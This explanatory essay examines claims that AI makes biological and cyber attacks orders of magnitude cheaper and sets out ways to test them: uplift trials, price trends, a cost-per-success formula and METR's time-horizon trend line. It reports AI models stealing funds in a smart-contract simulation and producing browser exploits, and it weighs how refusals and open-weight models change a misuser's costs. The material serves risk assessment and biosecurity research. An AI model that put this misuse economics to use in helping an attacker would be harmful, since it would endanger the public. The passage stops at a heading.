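# Claims that AI makes dangerous technical tasks ten or a hundred times cheaper, and how to check them

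## What the claims say and what they rest on

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about laboratory work and find flaws in software. When a developer connects them to other programs, they can also carry out long series of steps on their own. Most of this is useful, but some of it bears on dangerous work that used to require years of training, above all in biology and in breaking into computers. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers have tried to estimate how much easier AI makes that work, and some give their answer in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A task that becomes one order of magnitude cheaper costs a tenth as much, and a task that becomes two orders cheaper costs a hundredth as much.

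### Three published claims

The largest figure comes from a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (April 2025), which argues that public models with a virologist's skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". The argument starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The benchmark, called the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, and OpenAI's model o3 outscored about 95% of the expert virologists who took it.

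The rest of the argument is about how many people have the skills. The writers say risk depends on that number, on whether those people intend harm, and on how severe the harm could be. The top programmes have produced a few hundred virologists, who have not wanted to start a pandemic. The writers conclude that if chatbots give hundreds of millions of people the same skills, the probability of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude. Only the number of people with access to a skill grows by a known amount here. The growth in risk is inferred from that number, and the inference needs further assumptions about who those people are and what they would manage to do. The writers concede that no freely available model could yet create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

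In a project for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI models could steal from smart contracts. These are programs that hold and move funds on a blockchain, and their code is often public. The researchers gave the models contracts that real thieves had already robbed, ran every attack in a simulator so that no real funds moved, and added up what each model stole. On contracts robbed after the models' training data ended, simulated revenue roughly doubled every 1.3 months over a year. This growth in revenue is easy to mistake for a fall in cost. The researchers measured effort separately, and it changed more slowly. An attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful attacks from the same computing budget as six months earlier.

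The third claim is about uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, released its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compares two groups of novices, meaning people with little or no training in the field. One group used leading AI models to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The other had only the internet, and its result is called the baseline. The novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9.

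Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* changed the figure slightly, reporting that AI made success "almost five times more likely". The 4.7 is a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), not of probabilities. If 10 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone, multiplying their odds by 4.7 gives about 34 successes in 100, which is 3.4 times as many. If 40 in 100 succeed without AI, the same odds ratio gives about 76, which is less than double. The press wording is close to right only when success without AI is rare. Even a fivefold increase is less than one order of magnitude, and so is the top of the confidence interval.

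### From doubling times to orders of magnitude

A doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity doubles, if it grows at a constant rate. To compare one with a claim about factors of ten takes a short conversion. A quantity with a doubling time of *d* days doubles 365/*d* times in a year, and each doubling is worth log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, of an order of magnitude. So:

$$\text{orders of magnitude per year} = \frac{0.301 \times 365}{d}$$

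The numerator is about 110, so a quantity that doubles every 110 days grows tenfold in a year, and one that doubles every 55 days grows a hundredfold. The same formula works for a falling cost if *d* is the time the cost takes to halve.

For the smart-contract study, 1.3 months is about 40 days, which gives 2.8 orders of magnitude a year, or growth by a factor of roughly 600. The UK AI Security Institute's report contains a much slower trend for computer intrusion. It concerns the length of cyber task that a model completes half the time, with length measured as the time a human expert would need, and that length doubled roughly every eight months. Eight months is about 243 days, so the formula gives 0.45 orders a year, not quite a threefold increase. (The institute describes eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the growth may have been faster.)

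A small error in a short doubling time makes a large difference to growth over a year. If the simulated takings had doubled every two months, they would have grown 64-fold in the year instead of 600-fold, but a headline could describe either rate as "a doubling every month or two".

Xiao and colleagues plot their result on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. The step from 10,000 to 100,000 dollars is as tall as the step from 100,000 to a million. Steady doubling appears as a straight line, which makes this the right scale for spotting a constant growth rate. A straight line is not in itself a reason to expect the trend to continue, though it makes extending the trend tempting. The researchers expect the line to flatten eventually.

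| Source | What grows | Compared with | Stated size | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | People with access to expert virology skills | A few hundred trained virologists | Hundreds of millions of people | About 6, once |
| Xiao and colleagues | Simulated theft from smart contracts | Earlier AI models | Doubling every 1.3 months | About 2.8 a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Odds that a novice writes a feasible protocol | Novices with the internet only | 4.7 times | About 0.7, once |
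| UK AI Security Institute | Length of cyber task a model completes half the time | Earlier AI models | Doubling every eight months | About 0.45 a year |

Ranking these rows against each other would be a mistake, because two are yearly rates, two are single jumps, and their baselines differ. The baseline is the number of trained specialists for the commentary and older models for the trends. Only the protocol comparison uses what an ordinary person could do anyway. Quoting the six orders of magnitude in the first row as uplift for a novice changes both the quantity and the baseline. No row gives the cost of completing a dangerous task, which is what "ten times cheaper" would ordinarily refer to.

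### The chain from a test score to harm

Most forecasts of harm rely on a chain of five steps, whether or not the forecaster spells them out. A model scores well on a benchmark, so it can help someone. With that help, the person can complete a dangerous task. Because the task is now within reach, more people attempt it, and more attempts lead to more harm. Each step needs its own evidence, because strong results at one step don't establish the next.

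A model can help people much less than its own test score suggests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while biology novices using AI models scored 28%. The novices beat the experts' average of 22% but scored only about half as high as the models alone. The novices may have used weaker models, so the size of the gap is rough. The UK AI Security Institute says of its own tests of scientific knowledge that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives.

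The institute's figure of 4.7 is for written protocols, which a person still has to carry out with real materials. When it announced the report, the UK government (2025) described the results as coming from controlled tests, not real-world use. The non-profit Active Site tested 153 people with minimal biology experience in a wet lab (a laboratory for physical biological work) and found that AI did not significantly improve their performance on tasks relevant to producing a virus.

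Whether people who are able to carry out an attack will attempt one depends on motive, which no test of a model measures. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same publication that having the skills doesn't necessarily translate into wanting to use a bioweapon. The rarity of attacks is decent evidence about people who have spent years on a scientific career, but much weaker evidence about people who would gain the ability through AI, since they may have little in common with trained scientists.

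An attempt can also do less harm than its planners intended. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the group had not worked out where and how to release the sarin, and that the toll could otherwise have been in the hundreds or more. A group with money and some technical skill fell far short of its aim when it released the agent, but AI models are fairly good at planning and logistics and could help another group with that step. Most evaluations only go as far as producing the agent, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, says that the operational side is less well understood.

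The argument from benchmark to harm takes fewer steps for some computer intrusion than for biology. In the smart-contract study, the model acted alone, so there was no person to help, and a successful attack in the simulator was close to the completed task. It remained unclear whether anyone would run such attacks on live systems and what defenders would do in the meantime. Because of this difference, confidence in a claim about one domain does not justify the same confidence in a claim about the other.

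### Who is worried, and about which link

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one of the best-known statements of the concern in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune (2026) reported the essay's release on 26 January 2026 and noted that he had been warning about AI and bioweapons for years. In the passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He fears that there may be many such people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. He adds that existing experts might also become able to do more damage.

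This argument is about the attempt link. It requires only a very small fraction of a very large group to be dangerous, but it also requires an easy way to kill millions, and for that Amodei relies on AI's continued progress. His broader forecast is that AI will surpass humans at essentially everything within a few years if the exponential trend continues. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him saying that this condition "is not certain", though he counts a decade of history in its favour.

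Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave a more guarded warning in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. He said AI is "already supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity. Among misuses of AI, he gave the most weight to its potential to change the stakes on bioweapons, but he called that potential "not yet realised", as LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reported. Answering questions afterwards, he said that comparatively unsophisticated actors might gain capability if the guardrails on AI models did not work as intended. His claim about biology is therefore conditional, and he gave no multiplier. He also announced a centre at MI5 to assess AI threats and "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

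Several specialists in biology and weapons history doubt that information was ever the main obstacle. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology and immunology at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. When a delicate experiment fails, somebody has to recognise what went wrong, and textbooks alone don't teach that. Researchers call this kind of skill tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who took oral histories from people in cold war weapons programmes, adds a problem specific to AI, which is that a user who needs the model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad.

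In remarks that Digi24 relayed from The Guardian, Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says that practical experience, materials, equipment, testing, large-scale production and dispersal remain serious obstacles. Enikos' *MI5*, a Greek account of the same article, reports that she is most concerned today about organisations and states that already have laboratories and trained scientists, because AI amplifies their expertise. If she is right, a trial that finds no benefit for novices could still miss the people who gain most. The evidence for her view is mixed so far. Anthropic found that its models helped PhD-level experts work much faster and write better protocols than experts with only the internet, but according to the Hindustan Times every one of those protocols contained an error that would have made it fail.

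Scientists at SecureBio, which helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test, disagree that the need for tacit knowledge is reassuring. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, draws on the group's combined laboratory experience of about 60 years to argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. On that view, security policy should not rely on people's inexperience. They disagree with Imperiale partly about a matter of fact, which is how much practice the easiest dangerous task requires. Trials in a real laboratory can narrow that disagreement but may not settle it quickly. Joe Torres, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial, says its findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background, while his co-author Luca Righetti says nobody should dismiss the fact that some of the novices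 succeeded at all.

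## Restating the claim as a cost per completed task

A forecast that AI will make a dangerous task ten times cheaper compares two costs, often without giving either. Suppose somebody claims that AI will soon make breaking into company networks a hundred times cheaper. Almost any later result would fit some reading of that claim, so nobody could show it to be wrong. Answering the questions in the table below would narrow the claim to a single reading and make it testable. The claim and the answers in the table are invented.

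| Question | An answer precise enough to test |
|---|---|
| Which task? | Taking control of one named machine on a practice network built for the test |
| Done by whom? | People with two years of general programming and no security training |
| At what success rate? | At least 20% of attempts |
| Compared with what baseline? | Similar people with the internet and ordinary software, but no AI |
| By what date? | 31 December 2028 |
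| Which costs count? | AI use, working time at a stated wage, training, hired people, checking and materials, with the risk of getting caught as a separate figure |

The restated claim is that, by the end of 2028, such people using AI will take over the machine for at most a hundredth of what it costs similar people without AI.

Whether the claim holds can depend on who is doing the task and what the AI is compared with. Without AI, a novice may mainly have to pay for years of training, and an expert for working hours, so AI could cut the cost a hundredfold for the novice but only by a third for the expert. A model that is ten times cheaper to use than last year's may still be no cheaper than the free software people used before either model existed.

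The risk of getting caught is hard to put in dollars, so it's better to report it as a separate figure than to include a guess in the total. The risk grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt carries a 2% chance of detection, someone who makes twenty attempts has about a one-in-three chance of being detected at least once. A method that costs little per attempt but rarely works could therefore be a bad choice for someone who needs to stay hidden.

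### The formula and its assumptions

Once the questions have answers, the cost per success follows from a short formula:

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{AI use} + \text{human labour} + \text{checking} + \text{materials}}{\text{success rate}}$$

The top line is the cost of one attempt. Dividing it by the success rate adds the cost of the failures. At a success rate of 5%, one success takes twenty attempts on average, so a completed task costs twenty times as much as a single attempt.

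In an invented example, each attempt at a task uses $10 of AI and $90 of human checking, has no other costs, and succeeds 5% of the time. The cost per success is $100 divided by 0.05, or $2,000. The next table shows what happens when one or two of these numbers change.

| Change | AI use | Checking | Success rate | Cost per success | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $90 | 5% | $2,000 | 1 |
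| AI price falls fiftyfold | $0.20 | $90 | 5% | $1,804 | 1.1 |
| Success rate doubles | $10 | $90 | 10% | $1,000 | 2 |
| Success rate rises tenfold | $10 | $90 | 50% | $200 | 10 |
| AI price falls fiftyfold, checking tenfold | $0.20 | $9 | 5% | $184 | 10.9 |

In the second row, the price of AI fell by 1.7 orders of magnitude, but the cost of the task fell by only 0.04. Even if AI were free, each success would still cost $1,800. If the split had been $90 for AI and $10 for checking, the same fall in price would have cut the cost per success to $236, making it 8.5 times cheaper. A claim based on AI prices can therefore be nearly right for work that a model does almost alone but badly wrong for work that needs people and materials, because cheaper AI doesn't lower the cost of steps that don't use it.

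The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Even then, $2,000 is an average, and spending that much doesn't guarantee a success. Twenty attempts at 5% give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes 59 attempts, or $5,900. In practice, the same missing skill can spoil every attempt a person makes. If half of a group succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do, the group's success rate is still 5% and its cost per success is still $2,000. But the capable half pay an average of $1,000 per success, and the rest get nothing however much they spend.

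It also assumes that people can recognise a failure. This is easy in a simulated theft from a smart contract, because the money either moves or doesn't. But a laboratory product can look right and be useless, and Ouagrham-Gormley warns about users who can't tell when a model's advice is bad. Such a user either pays somebody competent to check the result or stops, wrongly believing the task is complete.

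Checking is also necessary in ordinary office work. A November 2026 report by Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to the summary on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, none met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general capability index. The tasks were not dangerous, but the result is a reason not to set the checking term to zero, even for the best available model.

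The formula counts only what a person pays at each attempt, so one-off costs have to be added separately. If the $2,000 task first requires $20,000 of training, the first success costs $22,000, and making AI free saves $200 of that. If the model's guidance could replace the training, the total would drop to $2,000, making the first success eleven times cheaper with no change in the price of AI. Amodei's worry about malicious but otherwise average people is about this saving on training, and so are the trials with novices. Falling AI prices are almost no evidence for or against that saving.

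### Falling prices per token

AI companies charge by the token, which is usually a short word or a few letters, and quote prices per million tokens. Many of the steepest declines cited are in token prices. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* gives an example from Stanford's AI Index 2025. The price of using a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a more than 280-fold drop in 23 months, or about 19-fold (1.3 orders of magnitude) a year.

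Epoch AI measured how fast the token price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, using six benchmarks and three years of data. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year (1.6 orders of magnitude). Across all the benchmark scores studied, the yearly fall ranged from ninefold to 900-fold (0.95 to 2.95 orders). The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch warned that they might not persist. Because the rates vary so widely, anyone who quotes a single one needs to specify the benchmark and score.

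These figures leave out how many tokens a task takes. Reasoning models produce long intermediate text before they answer, and customers pay for that text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight such models on nine kinds of task, including competition mathematics and programming, and compared list prices with actual bills. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in the worst case 28 times more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more to run on all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly five and a half times as many tokens.

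### Falling prices per task

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a test, then estimated how the cost changed over time among models with the same score. The main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who cared only about those two things would not choose it. On science and mathematics tests, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year, or 0.7 to 1.0 orders of magnitude. The average for software engineering was similar but much less certain, with only 21 data points.

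Holding the score fixed also holds the success rate fixed, so the cost per attempt and the cost per correct answer fall at the same rate. The result is therefore a trend in cost per success for tasks where AI use is the only cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Erol and colleagues (2025) that a similar measure, cost-of-pass, fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The rate can vary just as widely within a single test. On the science questions, costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

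A newer estimate has costs falling slightly faster. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought* in 2026. They found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. That is roughly 13-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. Pplware's Portuguese account of the report, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, says Emberson and Roodman counted the tokens that models actually used on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and puzzle games. At each date they took the cheapest model that reached a given score. Costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games and by 50% to 52% on the mathematics, or between 7-fold and 19-fold a year.

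In the report's most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered science questions at about $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score at $0.0004 each, a 725-fold drop. At that pace, costs would fall about 80-fold a year, six times the average that Emberson and Roodman found. A large part of such a drop can come from a single pricing decision. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced an 80% cut to Luna's price, effective that day, which is a drop of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

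Accounts of the report differ on whether the fall is slowing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that costs fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% two years later, and suggests that AI progress itself may be slowing. In the other two accounts, the price of a given score falls by 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it and by 32% a quarter two years later. If that is right, the price of a dangerous task that AI has only just become able to do would be at the start of its steepest fall. At 66% a quarter, the price would fall 75-fold in a year, while at 32% it would fall less than fivefold.

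Emberson and Roodman warn against treating their numbers as exact, because they have only three years of data and developers may train models specifically to do well on public tests. Tom's Hardware reports that costs fell faster on tests without randomised elements to prevent this, so some of the measured fall probably reflects preparation for the tests. Pplware adds that real users save less because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

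In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a far slower fall. He estimated how the token price of a model with a given capability changed across the whole market, not only among the cheapest models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 0.22 orders of magnitude a year. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered his data, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

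Zhu's and Epoch's rates differ partly because prices across the whole market don't fall at the same rate as prices for a buyer who always picks the cheapest suitable model. But when Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a set level of capability, its token price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, which is well below the slowest rate in Epoch's range. The two studies also cover different periods and capability levels, and nobody has yet reconciled their results.

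Zhu's three series for the price per completed task move in different directions. One rises by 36% a year from April 2025 (+0.13 orders of magnitude), another rises by 120% a year from September 2025 (+0.34), and the last falls by 38% a year from March 2026 (−0.21). The margin of error on each includes no change, and Zhu withdrew a per-task result that he had reported in an earlier version. His source had counted the tokens per task only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's work. His failure to find a fall is therefore not evidence against the fall they found.

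| Source | What the price buys | Change in a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's AI Index, in PYMNTS | Tokens at GPT-3.5's level | 19-fold fall | −1.3 |
| Epoch AI | Tokens at a fixed benchmark score | 9-fold to 900-fold fall | −0.95 to −2.95 |
| Zhu | Tokens at a fixed capability, whole market | 1.7-fold fall | −0.22 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold fall | −0.7 to −1.0 |
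| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question at a fixed score | 13-fold fall | −1.1 |
| Zhu | A completed task at a fixed capability | Direction unclear | +0.34 to −0.21 |

The best-supported estimate is that the price of AI use falls about tenfold a year for a buyer who always picks the cheapest adequate model, on tasks that resemble exam questions. In the invented example, a year at that rate would cut the cost of AI use from $10 to $1 and the cost per success from $2,000 to $1,820.

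Chips account for only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to more efficient models and methods, and some of the rest to competition between sellers. The part from competition can't continue indefinitely, because sellers eventually run out of profit margin to give up.

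### The newest abilities cost more

All of these price falls are for abilities that some model already had. The trend is different for a dangerous task that only the latest models can do. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year (0.5 to 1.3 orders of magnitude), because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. Their extreme example is OpenAI's o3 in its most expensive setting, which cost about $3,000 per task on a set of abstract puzzles.

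List prices show a similar split between cheap and expensive models. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into market tiers and found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or 0.27 and 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. Flagship prices had almost no steady trend, which Du attributes to the premium on reasoning models, whose prices averaged 31.5 times those of models without reasoning. A forecast that combines a flagship model's capability with the price trend for economy models therefore assumes a combination that nobody sells yet.

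A more expensive AI run may still be good value if the task is bigger. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an analysis comparing the cost of using AI for a task with the cost of paying a human to do it. Among the tasks that models completed, AI spending was no higher relative to human cost on longer tasks than on shorter ones. When Redwood capped AI spending at between a quarter and a thirty-second of the human cost, progress towards longer tasks was just as fast. Redwood acknowledges that models complete few long tasks, and that these are probably the cheap ones. The cost per completed task also has to include failed runs. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, a 50% success rate doubles the cost per completed task.

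At any one date, the choice of model can affect cost more than a year of price cuts. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that work with data and priced each run at the rates of 6 October 2026. A basic run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while one with the open-weight model GLM cost at most $0.055, a factor of about 154. If AI use were the only cost, Astra would have to succeed 154 times as often to match GLM's cost per completed task. If checking each attempt cost $90, Astra would need to succeed only 9% more often, for instance 5.5% of the time instead of 5%. Somebody who has to pay for checking, or who runs a risk at each attempt, therefore has good reason to choose the more expensive model.

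### What a misuser would pay

A list price applies only to customers the developer is willing to serve. Developers train their commercial models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can close the accounts of people who keep making them. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so repeated attempts are not independent, and a success rate from tests in which the model cooperated will make the cost per completed task look too low. If the model refuses every time, the success rate is zero and the task can't be completed at any token price. The list price also leaves out the risks created by account controls. A closed account can end a project partway through, and payment details and stored requests make it easier to trace the person responsible.

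Open-weight models change this calculation because anyone can download them, and the developer can't see the requests or withdraw the model later. For someone whom commercial services would refuse, the calculation depends on how soon an open-weight model has the ability in question.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of three months on its general capability index. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months for the period since January. Epoch AI said the gap in capability was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for computer intrusion, at six to seven months as of 16 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. The leading open-weight model on its cyber index was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag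 was about seven months. The general figure is therefore a poor guide to any particular skill, and Epoch's page gives no lag for laboratory biology.

A forecast about misuse should use the date when an open-weight model can do the task, unless there is evidence that the safeguards on commercial models fail. If open-weight models continue to lag on cyber tasks by as much as they do now, a claim that holds for the best closed model at the end of 2027 would hold for them around the middle of 2028. In those six to seven months, the price would fall about fourfold at Emberson and Roodman's average rate, and nearly ninefold or more at the faster rate for new abilities. Their benchmarks contain no intrusion tasks, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that the delay gives defenders time but doesn't keep the price at its high launch level.

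Downloading an open-weight model is free, but running a large one requires expensive chips, bought or rented. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. People who rent larger machines can use stronger open-weight models sooner, but the rental company may keep records.

One dangerous task now has a measured price. In October 2026, Aiden Ament, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on a web browser at roughly $1,000 each. This figure is much closer to a cost per success than any token price is. Before using it in a claim, a reader would want to know whether it covers failed attempts and the researchers' own time. It would support "ten times cheaper" only if the same attacks would cost people with the same skills about $10,000 each without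 AI.

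## Checking the trend line and how far it can be extended

The $1,000 price of the browser attack applies to a single date. A claim about 2028 or 2030 usually comes from extending a line through past measurements, and the choices made in fitting that line can matter more than the measurements. A reader can check the line by finding out what its vertical axis measures, counting the data points, seeing which models they represent, refitting the line from other start dates, looking for a ceiling, and working out how far off the extension could be.

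The best-known trend line of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### How METR builds the line

METR starts with how long each task takes a person. As of January 2026, its set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most of the tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses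 an estimate.

Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to that model's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which *p* is one half), and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

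Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope of that line gives the doubling time.

### What is on the vertical axis

A model with an eight-hour time horizon can manage tasks difficult enough to take a person about eight hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster. The human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, who need longer than somebody who already knows the code. METR also doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could each do one. An intruder whose project splits into short independent pieces may therefore need a model with a much shorter horizon than the project's total length suggests.

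A time horizon leaves out the price of running the model, the wages of anyone who helps, and the money lost on failed runs, so it doesn't measure cost. At OpenAI, ability and spending rose together. The company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In October the median researcher used about $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Researchers were running many more agents at once, so these figures don't show whether each completed task became cheaper or more expensive.

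If the cost of an attempt stays the same, the logistic curve can be used to convert growth in the horizon into a change in cost per success, which can be surprisingly small. In March, METR (2026) published figures that put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. On a curve of that shape, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed at a 40-hour task 20% of the time, one with a 40-hour horizon 50% of the time, and one with a 400-hour horizon 80% of the time. The horizon grows a hundredfold from the first model to the last, but the cost per success falls only fourfold. The fall would be larger from a starting success rate near zero, but METR has no tasks long enough to measure that end of the curve reliably.

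Equal multiples on the axis may not be equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

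METR puts the horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so between those two releases models crossed the easy stretch. A trend line that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes some of that crossing, so it may overstate the pace of progress on tasks that take days.

Time horizons estimated from real work are much shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal company data to estimate the length of research task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty or impossible tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam notes that experts may finish METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR timed, which would reduce the gap to three- or fourfold. The longer horizons in his comparison were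 also predicted from a general capability index, not measured by METR. OpenAI warns that its employees may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and a shift towards harder tasks would hide some of the progress. None of these tasks is an intrusion or a biology experiment, so a forecast about either would need separate evidence that the trend applies to it.

### How many points, and which models

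When METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in its earlier version. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The revised table lists 11 models as state of the art. METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the trend line from 2019 combines old and new estimates. A line starting in 2024 is fitted to fewer than 11 points, and METR gave no confidence interval for its slope.

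Each point is also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The errors are partly shared because every model attempts the same tasks, so a few unusual tasks can raise or lower several points together. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original work's main authors said that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, though he still believed in the core results.

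Which models are included can also change the slope. METR doesn't claim to cover every leading model, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models that have no time horizon. A missing model matters most near the end of a short trend line, where one point can noticeably change the slope.

Including unreleased models can change the measured trend, as a dispute in November 2026 showed. METR had spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its evidence included Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines benchmark scores and differs from the time horizon. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that, by this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because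 it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Judging from public models alone, a critic could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes this but says that the unreleased models rule out that explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several different sets of models and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. A jump raises the forecast for every later date by the same amount, but a steeper slope adds more each year. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

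### Moving the start date

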